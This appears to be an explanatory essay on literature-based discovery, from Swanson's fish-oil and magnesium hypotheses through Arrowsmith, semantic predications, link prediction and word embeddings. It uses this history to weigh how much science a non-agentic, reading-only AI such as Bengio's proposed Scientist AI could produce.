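# What literature-based discovery shows about the scientific value of non-agentic AI

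## What non-agentic AI is and what counts as a discovery

Literature-based discovery is the search for new scientific hypotheses in published research. One article may report that A affects B, and another, in a separate field, that B affects C. If nobody has read both, the possibility that A affects C goes unnoticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such overlooked conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986, the year he proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes. Researchers have since written several generations of software to look for such links. Many now use large language models for this task, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write and answer questions.

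Links are easy to find, but it is hard to pick out the few that are new, plausible and interesting enough for a scientist to spend months on. In an essay for the OECD, four practitioners, including Smalheiser and Hahn-Powell, call the number of possible A-to-C links astronomical.

After forty years, literature-based discovery has the longest record on how much new science a machine can produce if it only reads. This question has recently become practical because Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other researchers want to build powerful AI that explains and predicts without acting. They think it would be safer, and they expect it to speed up research too. Forgoing AI agents would slow science only a little if reading is enough for most discoveries, but it would slow science more if progress comes mainly from systems that test their own ideas.

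### Where reading fits in the research cycle

Empirical research runs in a loop. Scientists observe something, think of hypotheses that would explain it, choose an experiment that could distinguish between them, run it, and revise their beliefs based on the result. They then repeat the process with the new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle in roughly these terms. Few laboratories follow the steps in such a neat order, but the description is a reasonable guide to which steps require physical action.

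Hypothesizing is desk work, and it is the step that reading helps most. Choosing an experiment is also desk work, in principle. A system that has several rival theories and can estimate what each predicts can look for the experiment whose outcome would most reduce its uncertainty about which theory is true.

Observation is harder to classify. A system that only reads has access to an immense number of observations, but other people chose what to measure and what to report. It can revise its conclusions when someone gives it a new result, but until then it can only reconsider old results. Reading cannot replace running an experiment, though a good enough forecast of the result may sometimes make the experiment unnecessary.

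Mathematics and parts of computer science are an exception. There the "experiment" is a calculation, a program test or a proof, so a computer can both propose and test an idea without a laboratory. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) observes that AI systems' claims have much stronger support when a proof checker or a program test can check them. Because a system working in mathematics can find out whether it is wrong, its success there is weak evidence about what a system could do for biology by reading alone.

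### Agents, affordances and goals

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on three factors.

A system's affordances are the actions open to it, and so the effects it can bring about. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, has none, however intelligent they are. Internet access adds many, since the head of a large organisation could now do the whole job remotely. A system cut off from the network still has some, because a human operator reads its output and may act on it.

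A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome over another, all else being equal. By this definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities is not, though it acquires a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Bengio and colleagues hold that a language model has no goals when it has only learned the patterns of human text, but that it usually gains some in later training, when developers reward the answers people like. Even without that later training, a model can serve a goal if a surrounding program writes the goal into every prompt and carries out the replies.

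Intelligence, the remaining factor, covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

Non-agentic AI is AI that answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals through actions in the world. This definition does not limit how intelligent it can be. Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that is meant to be intelligent, have no goals and produce only one kind of output. Given a question and a possible answer, it returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory between queries.

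A non-agentic AI would still need to understand agents, since much of science and nearly all of medicine involves people with goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system that honestly predicts what an agent will do from an agent that skews its predictions to bring about some outcome. They call their predictor "disinterested", meaning that its training gives it no stake in which outcomes follow from its answers. They would put any agency a task requires in separate program code around the predictor, where people can inspect it. They also concede that someone could build the predictor into an agentic system. "Non-agentic" therefore describes a component and how its developers trained it, and does not guarantee that a system built around that component will be non-agentic.

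A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If software suggests a drug and a hospital tries it, the software has affected the hospital's patients. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may therefore count as an indirect kind of agent.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses another definition, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed in 2025. It defines agents as systems that can pursue goals in several domains, through increasingly complex and consequential actions, with little outside control. A robot that only pipettes yeast would not qualify because its work is too narrow, yet it plainly acts on the world in pursuit of a goal. The three-factor account works better for comparing scientific software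 because it treats a system's goals separately from the range of domains it can work in.

Software engineers use "agent" in a much weaker sense, for a language model with a role, a set of instructions and perhaps some tools, so a "multi-agent" system can have almost no power to act outside a chat window. Google's Co-Scientist is an example. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that all run on the company's Gemini model. One drafts hypotheses, another reviews them, a third ranks them in a tournament of simulated debates, and a fourth rewrites the better ones, while a supervisor allocates computing resources. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) classifies Co-Scientist as a scientific agent because such systems break a large objective into parts and work on it at length, with their agents criticising one another's proposals.

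Nearly all of this activity, though, consists of copies of a model exchanging text. A scientist types in a research goal, can debate ideas with the system by chat, and receives ranked hypotheses and suggested protocols. Co-Scientist can search the web and use specialised AI models, so it can do a little more than a plain chatbot, but it cannot do laboratory work. When the team tested Co-Scientist's ideas for treating leukemia, oncologists chose which drugs to try and people ran the experiments. According to a Nature Asia press summary of the 2026 papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, a comparable system from the research organisation FutureHouse, both teams expect a scientist always to be in the loop.

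Co-Scientist is not a clear example of non-agentic AI either. It uses tools and works over many steps toward a goal that its user sets. But it influences the physical world through people who can ignore it, and a reader can't judge that influence from the number of "agents" it contains.

### Three arrangements

Asking who does what is more informative. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, point out that a person may carry out every step of experiments that an algorithm chooses, or make all the choices and leave every step to a liquid-handling robot. They therefore assess the connected system, including human decisions, so that the platform's name does not obscure who was responsible for what. The same approach gives three arrangements.

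| Arrangement | Who picks the experiment | Who runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system only reads | People, if anyone does | People, if anyone does | Arrowsmith |
| The system proposes and people test | The system suggests, people decide | People | Co-Scientist |
| The system runs its own tests | The system | The system, through laboratory robots | Eve |

The practical difference between these systems is feedback. A read-only system proposes hypotheses and receives no results unless they appear years later in the literature it reads. When people test a system's proposals, they can give it the results, but only as fast as they can work. A system that runs its own tests can use a result to choose another experiment the same day.

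Agency does not rise quite steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. The Scientist AI belongs in the middle row because Bengio and colleagues would have it select informative experiments for humans to perform, yet it is by design less agentic than Co-Scientist in the same row. In the bottom row, a machine may have real goals and real affordances, but only within the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues mention a robotic apparatus for drug discovery as an example of a narrow agent, whose limited capabilities might make it safe enough to operate. Comparing the rows therefore mostly measures the value of getting experimental results back, and only loosely the value of having an agent.

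Another confound is that the early read-only programs were not only unable to act but also very poor readers. They matched words and phrases without understanding the sentences. Where their hypotheses disappointed, the reason may have been a lack of intelligence rather than an inability to act.

### What counts as a discovery

A system can look much better or worse at discovery depending on what its makers mean by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* distinguishes a narrow sense, the moment of having a new idea, from a broad one, successful inquiry as a whole. William Whewell, the Victorian philosopher of science, took the broad view in 1840. He thought a discovery required a "happy thought", then binding a set of facts together under the new idea, then verification. Most later philosophers have used the word more narrowly and left verification out.

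Literature-based discovery takes its name from the narrow sense. The software produces a candidate for a happy thought, sometimes with the supporting facts attached. *Literature-Related Discovery* (Kostoff, Block and colleagues, 2007), a sceptical review from the US Office of Naval Research and its collaborators, calls an untested link only a "potential discovery". It adds that joining two unconnected topics is necessary but far from sufficient for a discovery. Two literatures may have stayed apart because nobody noticed the value of combining them, or because combining them has little value.

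A hypothesis can also be novel, true or important without being all three. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example that if the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too. Someone could have been the first to write that down, and it was quite likely to be true, but it would not have surprised any specialist. An unsurprising hypothesis can still be important, and this one might have mattered a good deal to a hospital that had run out of dexamethasone. Smalheiser and colleagues think that the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. A program can therefore score well on accuracy by proposing obvious hypotheses, or on novelty by proposing nonsense.

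What people know about a hypothesis after it leaves the machine falls on a ladder of evidence, from weak to strong:

1. Readers judge it novel. Experts, or other AI models, look at the proposal and rate it.
2. Other scientists later publish it, having reached the same claim independently.
3. A laboratory experiment supports it.
4. A clinical trial supports it or, in mathematics, someone proves it.

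Ratings are easy to collect, and they reflect whether an idea is new to the reader and appeals to them. Experts gave Co-Scientist's output on eleven research goals an average novelty score of 3.64 out of 5. Gottweis and colleagues note that such scores are subjective and no substitute for ground truth.

Later publication is better evidence, because the researchers who reach the claim are not evaluating the AI. For example, Co-Scientist proposed that certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species by using the tails of many different viruses, which matched a finding that a research group had already made but not yet published. Still, published claims can be false, and this test favours hypotheses that somebody was about to reach anyway, so a good but very unusual idea might get no credit for decades.

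The hardest step is from the laboratory to the clinic. Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukemia, suppressed several leukemia cell lines at very low doses. An earlier phase II (mid-stage) trial had found that the drug alone had limited efficacy in patients who had a particular mutation and whose leukemia had resisted treatment or come back. Co-Scientist proposed the drug for previously untreated patients, so the trial does not refute its proposal. But the cell tests could not have predicted the trial's result, and Gottweis and colleagues say that these tests do not replace preclinical and clinical assessment.

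Li suggests a useful way to read such reports: pair each claim the evidence supports with the stronger claim it does not. For example, a successful assay supports a drug candidate under the conditions of that assay, but does not establish that the candidate is a therapy. Similarly, a proof checker can certify that an argument meets its formal constraints without showing that the theorem explains anything in nature. The ladder measures only support for truth, so a result on the top rung may still be uninteresting.

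Most machine-made hypotheses have never been tested. Kostoff and colleagues warned that nobody can estimate the quality of these predictions without a great deal of testing, which is slow and expensive. By the early 2020s, Smalheiser and colleagues had counted roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups in literature-based discovery, and experiments had confirmed "some" of them. That is encouraging, but we can't calculate a hit rate without knowing how many of the 25 anyone had tried to test.

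## Swanson's method for joining separate literatures

Swanson thought undiscovered public knowledge was a side effect of specialisation. Nobody can follow all of science, so researchers divide it into specialties, and when a specialty outgrows what its members can read, it splits again. This keeps each literature manageable, but the number of possible connections between literatures grows much faster than the number of literatures. A hundred specialties make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), Swanson and his main collaborator, the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser, suggested that the "information explosion" might really be an explosion of unnoticed connections.

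Swanson's method was to look for pairs of literatures that were both complementary and noninteractive. Two literatures are complementary if together they suggest something useful that neither suggests alone. They are noninteractive if neither cites the other and no other articles cite the two together. Each condition is common by itself, but the combination is unusual because most literatures that bear on the same problem cite each other heavily, and most pairs that don't interact are unrelated. A connection found in such a pair therefore has a better chance of being both meaningful and new.

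Swanson and Smalheiser counted a connection as undiscovered if it was missing from the published record, even if a scientist had already thought of it privately. In a chapter of Bruza and Weeber's *Literature-based Discovery* (2008), Swanson conceded that no search can prove a connection is absent from everything ever written. His practical standard was a thorough search of the major databases. He also accepted some overlap between the two literatures, as long as a person could read the shared articles one by one.

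The same chapter gives an example from 1903. Gregor Mendel had crossed peas and concluded that paired traits separate in the seeds and pollen and then recombine at random. Other biologists, working with microscopes, had watched paired chromosomes separate as germ cells form. The two groups rarely cited each other. Walter Sutton, one of the microscopists, saw that if chromosomes carried the traits, their movements would explain Mendel's ratios. This founded the field of cytogenetics. Swanson cautioned that Sutton had needed inventiveness and a lot of background knowledge, and that even a supercomputer would have been little help once he had heard of Mendel's paper.

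### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. These were only the articles central to his argument. The full Raynaud's literature was much larger. Gordon and Dumais, in *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery* (1998), found that Medline, the main database of medical articles, had 560 records mentioning the disease from 1983 to 1985 alone.

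In the ABC model, A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's disease, and the B-terms are whatever connects them. Swanson relied mainly on three.

| Linking term (B) | What fish oil does | What happens in Raynaud's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity | Makes blood less viscous, so it flows more easily | Some patients have abnormally viscous blood |
| Platelet aggregation | Makes platelets less prone to clump | Platelets tend to clump more readily |
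| Vascular reactivity | Makes blood vessels less prone to constrict | Vessels constrict too strongly in the cold |

In each row, fish oil has the effect a patient would want, so it might relieve the disease. This hypothesis required no new experiment, and the steps are simple enough that a specialist who had read both sets of articles might have thought of it quickly. But the articles in each set almost never cited those in the other.

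Aamot (2014), in *Literature-based discovery for Oceanographic climate science*, relays Swanson and Smalheiser's account that Swanson found both the fish-oil connection and the ABC pattern by accident. He then used trial-and-error searches to bring the relevant articles together, and later looked for further cases deliberately. The example that launched the field is therefore good evidence that such links exist, but poor evidence of how often a systematic search would find one.

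DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) soon tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo. Neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking which. The fish-oil dose was large, with 3.96 g of eicosapentaenoic acid and 2.64 g of docosahexaenoic acid, the two main omega-3 fatty acids in fish. The team cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop.

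In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes over six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, benefited, but those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma, did not. Among primary patients whose attacks the team could trigger at the start, five of eleven on fish oil no longer had one at the six- or twelve-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. DiGiacomo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.05 for this difference. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.16, so if fish oil did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in six. Finger blood pressure in the coldest bath was also 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil, which makes the result more believable and promising, though the trial was very small.

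In a letter to an information science journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) cited an early report of this trial as support for his approach. That report described a possible benefit for Raynaud's patients in general, and only the full article restricted it to the primary form. Fish oil has not since become a standard treatment. Doctors usually advise patients to keep warm. If a patient needs a drug, the usual first choice is a calcium-channel blocker such as nifedipine, which relaxes the arteries.

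Swanson found no earlier article that proposed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, and the absence of cross-references makes it believable that he was first in print. The Albany doctors may well have reached the idea without him. They explained their trial by the favourable effect of omega-3 fatty acids on blood vessels when blood supply is poor, which a rheumatologist could know without reading any information science. If they did reach it independently, the trial is a clean test of Swanson's prediction, because the people running it had no stake in his method. But doctors might then have tried fish oil for Raynaud's at about the same time even if Swanson had never published.

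### Open and closed discovery

The accident suggested two kinds of search. In open discovery, the researcher starts with one concept and looks for others it might connect to. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects a link between two concepts and looks for what could explain it. In the steps below, A is the starting concept. Swanson often started from a disease and called it C, but the procedure is the same in either direction.

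Arrowsmith, the program that Swanson built to speed up his searches, originally carried out open discovery roughly as follows, according to Aamot:

1. Retrieve the titles of all Medline articles that have A in the title.
2. List the different words in those titles. Remove the words on a "stop list" of about 5,000 uninformative ones, and then any word that is less common in these titles than in Medline as a whole. The remaining words are candidate B-terms.
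3. Let the user delete B-terms that look unsuitable.
4. For each B-term left, retrieve the titles that contain it and filter their words in the same way. This gives a set of candidate C-terms for each B-term.
5. Rank the C-terms by the number of different B-terms that lead to them.

Most systems of this kind also discard any C-term that already appears with A in the literature, because someone has presumably noticed the connection.

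The frequency test in the second step is a crude comparison of rates. Suppose "viscosity" occurs in 6 of 300 titles about Raynaud's, or 2%, and in 0.1% of all Medline titles. It is twenty times as common in the Raynaud's titles as in Medline overall, so the test keeps it. "Patients" might occur in 5% of the Raynaud's titles and 6% of all titles, so the test removes it. A substance's final score is the number of remaining terms that lead to it. If viscosity, platelets and vasoconstriction all lead to fish oil, fish oil scores three, while a substance that only the platelet articles mention scores one.

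Closed discovery is shorter:

1. Choose both A and C, perhaps from a hunch or from the output of an open search.
2. Retrieve the titles about A and the titles about C.
3. List every word that occurs in both sets, leaving out the stop list.
4. For each shared word, display the A-titles that contain it next to the C-titles that contain it.
5. Read the titles and then the articles, and decide whether the word marks a real connection.

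Arrowsmith automated the retrieving, filtering and displaying. Its later web version also ranks the shared terms by relevance and can restrict them to a category, such as drugs or anatomical regions. A person still had to choose the problem, throw out useless terms and, above all, work out what the articles meant. Matching title words does not reveal whether fish oil thickens blood or thins it, because both findings produce the same match. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that recognising a meaningful association takes a high level of expertise in the subject, and they designed the software to stimulate human judgment rather than replace it.

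In another chapter of Bruza and Weeber, Smalheiser and his colleague Vetle Torvik describe a search that illustrates how a program and researchers divide the work. They were looking for links between microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, and Alu elements, short stretches of DNA that recur throughout the human genome. There were 970 articles on the first topic, 2,945 on the second and none on both. In less than a minute, the program found and ranked 1,428 words and phrases that appeared in titles from both sets. The researchers then spent about half an hour on the top hundred. The term "antisense RNA", ranked 54th, led them to a neglected Russian report that RNA copied from Alu elements might suppress genes containing matching sequences. This resembled how microRNAs work, a mechanism nobody had described in mammals when the report appeared.

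The program showed two old articles to people who could see why the pair mattered. The literature on microRNAs had given the Russian report a significance its authors could not have known about. Reading is well suited to this kind of discovery, which required no new data. But someone without Smalheiser and Torvik's training would probably have scrolled past line 54.

### How fast the candidates multiply

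Closed discovery produces one list of shared terms, which a patient reader can get through. Open discovery branches twice. If the literature on a disease yields 500 B-terms after filtering, and the literature on each B-term yields 300 C-terms, there are 150,000 paths from A to C. At one minute per path, which is too short to read an abstract carefully, a researcher would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

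The invented figure of 500 is plausible. Gordon and Dumais report that the Raynaud's records contained approximately 2,000 single words that occurred at least four times, before counting any phrases. Many paths end at the same C-term, so there are fewer separate hypotheses than paths, and Arrowsmith could rank C-terms by counting the paths that reach each one. But a general word such as "blood" connects to nearly everything in medicine, so a high count can also mean that the linking terms are vague. Later systems tried to improve the ranking by using medical concepts and networks of relations, and some could retrace Swanson's route to fish oil.

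Real chains of reasoning may also be longer than two steps. In a letter, Small and Garfield (1989) suggested that a third group of articles, on blood, might link the fish-oil and Raynaud's literatures. Fish oil would then affect one property of blood, that property would affect another, and the second would affect the disease. They recognised that this would increase the number of potential hypotheses, but thought the diversity "might be a good thing". With 300 further terms at the extra step, the 150,000 paths above become 45 million.

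Swanson's approach was to start with a well-defined problem and have a specialist repeatedly prune the possible paths. He expected many dead ends and a few promising leads. This works, but the results depend heavily on who uses the method, so when a search succeeds, it is hard to say how much the program contributed.

### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson found his second case by searching deliberately, so it is better evidence for the method than the first. In *A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures* (Swanson, 1989), he drew on 65 articles about migraine and 63 about magnesium. He set out eleven pairs of findings, each matching one from the migraine literature with one from the magnesium literature. Every pair was consistent with the idea that a lack of magnesium might help cause migraine. Aamot notes that this required reading hundreds of papers, which persuaded Swanson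 to write Arrowsmith.

One of the pairs concerns spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that moves slowly across the surface of the brain. Researchers suspected that it was involved in the early phase of a migraine attack, and magnesium can inhibit it. Another pair concerns epilepsy. Scientists had used magnesium-deficient rats to model epilepsy, and other work had associated epilepsy with migraine. The remaining nine involve stress, the reactivity of blood vessels, calcium-channel blockers, serotonin, platelets, inflammation, prostaglandins, the pain-signalling molecule substance P, and a shortage of oxygen in the brain.

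These connections vary considerably in strength. Spreading depression offers a mechanism, whereas the epilepsy link is only that magnesium deficiency resembles epilepsy, which resembles migraine. The connections also overlap, since platelets carry serotonin and prostaglandins affect how platelets clump. The eleven connections are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, though together they are more persuasive than one would be.

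By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than twelve groups of medical researchers who had reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or an improvement in patients who took magnesium. Some of these researchers used a new electrode to measure ionized magnesium, the free form in the blood, and found low levels in 42% of patients during a migraine attack and in 23% of patients with severe continuous headache. Total blood magnesium was normal in both groups of patients, so an ordinary blood test would have missed the difference.

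Measurements like these cannot show whether taking magnesium prevents attacks, and two double-blind trials from 1996 had conflicting results. Andreas Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients either 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the last four weeks, attack frequency had fallen by 41.6% in the magnesium group and 15.8% in the placebo group. Volker Pfaffenrath and colleagues gave a different magnesium salt to 35 patients and a placebo to 34. Ten patients in each group responded.

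Later reviews are favourable but hedged. *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) concludes that magnesium may be effective for prevention and, when given intravenously, for acute attacks, particularly in certain subsets of patients. *Magnesium in headache* (2011) lists several of Swanson's linking terms among the ways a deficiency could contribute: spreading depression, neurotransmitter release and platelet clumping. Domitrz and Cegielska (2022), in *Magnesium as an Important Factor in the Pathogenesis and Treatment of Migraine*, also treat deficiency as a likely part of the mechanism, but add that no convincing theory yet explains migraine in full. Magnesium is now a plausible and cheap preventive that seems to help some people. That is a better outcome than fish oil has had, and a success for a hypothesis formed by reading published research.

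The novelty of Swanson's link between magnesium and migraine is more doubtful. He wrote that the two literatures were isolated from each other "with a few exceptions". In 1985 the physiologist Burton Altura had already published an article on what magnesium's calcium-blocking properties might imply for treating migraine. Swanson added many connections and made a much fuller case, but he was not the first to propose a link in print.

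Swanson was not the first to use the approach on migraine. In 1981 the physiologist Tony Gardner-Medwin observed that a search would find many papers linking neuroglia (the supporting cells of the brain) to potassium, potassium to spreading depression, and spreading depression to migraine, but very few linking neuroglia to migraine directly. He then wrote a paper connecting the two. Swanson credited him with carrying out a core idea of literature-based discovery before the field existed. By 2007 the paper had about 100 citations, mostly from work on spreading depression. The hypothesis had drawn little attention, since Swanson could find only six articles in Medline on neuroglia and migraine together.

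### Why the inference can fail

In his early articles, Swanson compared the ABC pattern to a syllogism with "A causes B" and "B causes C" as the premises. In a 2008 chapter, he warned readers not to take the resemblance seriously. Most published links are associations, and association is not transitive, so A can be associated with B, and B with C, even when A is unrelated to C.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. If A and B have correlation r, and B and C have correlation s, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)). Suppose r and s are both 0.6, which would be strong for most of medicine. The range is then 0.36 ± 0.64, or −0.28 to 1, so more of A could go with less of C even though both published links are positive and correct. Two positive links guarantee a positive correlation between A and C only if r² + s² is greater than 1, which for equal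 correlations means that both exceed about 0.71.

Causal links are safer, but even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not have the expected effect on C. A drug may improve B but worsen C overall because it also harms the patient in another way. The dose that changes B in a dish may be too high for people to take safely. A substance may alter B in the blood when the disease depends on B in the brain. The first link may hold in healthy volunteers and the second in patients, who may respond differently. Even when the hypothesis works, it may work only for some people, as happened with primary and secondary Raynaud's.

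In two of the seven cases that Swanson and Smalheiser had published by 1996, researchers had already connected A and C, so the literatures were not isolated, and the aim was to find overlooked B-terms linking them. In one of these cases, clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link suggesting that it could worsen patients' cognitive problems. A reader who found only one of these links would have thought the matter more settled than it was. The warning was probably more useful than another argument in the drug's favour would have been.

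The other case, a hypothesis about estrogen and Alzheimer's, fared worse. Women who took estrogen after menopause seemed to develop Alzheimer's less often, and Swanson and Smalheiser proposed that estrogen's antioxidant activity might be part of the reason. The ABC argument that estrogen should protect against Alzheimer's looks sound, because estrogen counters oxidative damage, which may contribute to the disease. In 2003 the Women's Health Initiative Memory Study reported on a randomised trial of estrogen combined with progestin, another hormone, in 4,532 women aged 65 or older. Forty women on the hormones developed probable dementia, compared with 21 on placebo.

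The trial does not refute the antioxidant mechanism, because the women in it were older than many who start hormone therapy and took two hormones. An ABC argument skips over such differences in population and treatment. The original association may also have arisen because women who chose hormone therapy were healthier to begin with. A large enough literature will contain a plausible mechanism for almost anything, so adding one to such an association makes it more convincing without making it more likely to be causal.

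Swanson and Smalheiser had a fair reply to these objections. They wrote that the point was "not to 'prove' an AC linkage" but to draw attention to an association that might be worth investigating. By that standard, a wrong hypothesis does not discredit the method, since scientists often propose wrong hypotheses and use experiments to weed them out. But if the method only proposes hypotheses, its worth depends on how many survive testing and how much time and money is spent on those that fail, and we cannot learn either from two famous successes.

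Smalheiser and Torvik argue that literature-based discovery should not be judged by whether scientists test its predictions, or even by whether the predictions turn out to be true, because the method analyses the structure of the literature, not of nature. This is reasonable if the goal is a better search tool for researchers. It is less helpful for finding out how much science a machine can do by reading, where the truth of the predictions matters most. Their point about testing is stronger, because a hypothesis can go untested for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Alu idea was plausible, but it fell outside their existing grants and was unlikely to win a new one. For two other hypotheses, they emailed scientists who might have been interested and got either no answer or a short, rather dismissive one.

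## Ranking hidden links by computer, and testing them

Arrowsmith ranked hypotheses crudely, by counting linking terms. Researchers have since tried to replace that count with a score that puts good hypotheses near the top, where a scientist might read them. Most of their programs extract typed statements from text, predict missing links in a network, or turn words into vectors.

### Typed statements

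A typed statement, or semantic predication, has a subject, a named relation and an object, as in "aspirin inhibits platelet aggregation". SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, extracts such statements from medical abstracts. It matches phrases to concepts in a large medical thesaurus, looks for a word that signals a relation, and then finds a subject and an object that fit. It can also extract some relations that are expressed without a verb. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* gives the example "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs such as indomethacin", from which the program can record that indomethacin is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug.

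With typed statements, a researcher can ask for paths of a particular shape. A search for treatments might require that:

1. a disease raises some quantity B;
2. a drug lowers B;
3. no article already links the drug to the disease.

Fish oil and Raynaud's fit this pattern through blood viscosity. A substance that thickened the blood would fail at the second step, though Arrowsmith would have listed it. The simplest score is the number of different B-terms that complete the pattern. A program can also give more weight to statements that many articles support.

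In *A Graph-Based Recovery and Decomposition of Swanson's Hypothesis using Semantic Predications* (2013), Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues used typed statements to rebuild the fish-oil argument. They found 19 associations in it, the three famous ones and 16 finer steps, and their method recovered 14 of the 19. The method was only semi-automatic and needed structured background knowledge to fill gaps in the literature. Cameron and colleagues also knew which argument they were looking for. Their result shows that typed statements can express most of Swanson's reasoning, but picking that reasoning out of millions of other paths is much harder.

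A program can also find a correct link through uninformative linking terms. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, connected Raynaud's disease to fish oil using articles from 1960 to 1985, but at first the linking terms were "patient" and "volunteer helper". Blood viscosity appeared as a linking term only after they merged synonyms, such as "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon". They then removed whole categories of unhelpful concepts, including the one that contained "volunteer helper". Together the two steps cut the number of candidate pairs for that period from 1.8 billion to 224 million. After both steps, they used SemRep's statements to reproduce all seven earlier discoveries that they tried.

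Extracting relations from text is also unreliable. In "neither drug lowered viscosity", "neither" modifies "drug" but negates the whole claim. *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature* reports that an earlier version of its method handled this kind of negation badly. Because of one such error, a system can record a failed treatment as one that worked and use it as a link in a chain that looks promising.

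### Missing links in a network

A knowledge graph combines statements from articles with records from databases. Its nodes are things such as drugs, proteins and diseases, and its links are the known relations between them. Link prediction is the task of guessing which unlinked nodes should be linked.

The oldest scores look only at the neighbours that two nodes share:

- **Common neighbours** is the number of nodes linked to both.
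- **The Jaccard coefficient** divides that number by the number of nodes linked to either.
- **The Adamic/Adar index** adds up 1/log(k) over the shared neighbours, where k is how many links each neighbour has.

Suppose a drug has 10 neighbours, a disease has 20, and they share four. The first score is 4. The second is 4/26, or about 0.15, because they have 26 distinct neighbours between them. The third depends on which four they share. With natural logarithms, a shared protein with five links adds 0.62, while a shared node such as "blood" with 5,000 links adds 0.12. This weighting directly addresses the problem Arrowsmith had with vague terms. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025), a tutorial, applies all three scores to the Raynaud's and fish-oil literatures, using a network that links articles when other articles cite them together, and reports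 high accuracy.

Newer systems learn the score from examples. Developers train a model to distinguish known links from random unlinked pairs. The model then gives each new pair a number between 0 and 1, which is usually not the probability that the link is true, though people can easily read it that way. If the training set had equal numbers of known links and random pairs, even a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means only that this score is nine times as common among known links as among random pairs. If one candidate in 10,000 is a true link, a pair with that score has about a 0.09% chance of being one.

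The learned score also comes without an explanation. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a project that used neural networks to suggest drugs for COVID-19. The doctor checking the suggestions could not always see why the system had made them. Smalheiser and colleagues recommend then using a program like Arrowsmith to find articles that might explain the link.

### Word embeddings

Word embeddings do away with explicit statements. A program reads a large body of text and learns, for each word, a list of numbers that helps to predict the words around it. Words that occur in similar company get similar lists. Treating each list as a vector, the usual measure of similarity between two words u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

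cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, used about 3.3 million abstracts to train a program that represents each word as a vector of 200 numbers. They built no chemistry into the program, but adding and subtracting the vectors often produced chemical facts. For example, subtracting "NiFe" from "ferromagnetic" and adding "IrMn" gives a vector whose nearest word is "antiferromagnetic", and IrMn is antiferromagnetic. About half of such analogies were correct.

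They then ranked materials by how close each one was to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Of the compounds for which they also had physics calculations, 7,663 had never appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword. The researchers treated these as predictions. One high-ranking compound, CsAgGa2Se4, occurs near words such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which also occur near "thermoelectric". These shared words are the B-terms in Swanson's ABC model, and the ranking adds together a great many weak ones.

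The calculated power factor, an important part of thermoelectric performance, averaged 40.8 units for the top ten predictions, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. These values come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which are not very dependable here. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the calculated power factors had a rank correlation with experiment of only 31%, compared with 59% for the text-based ranking. But the text-based ranking had an advantage, because scientists had probably already written about many of those 83 materials as thermoelectrics.

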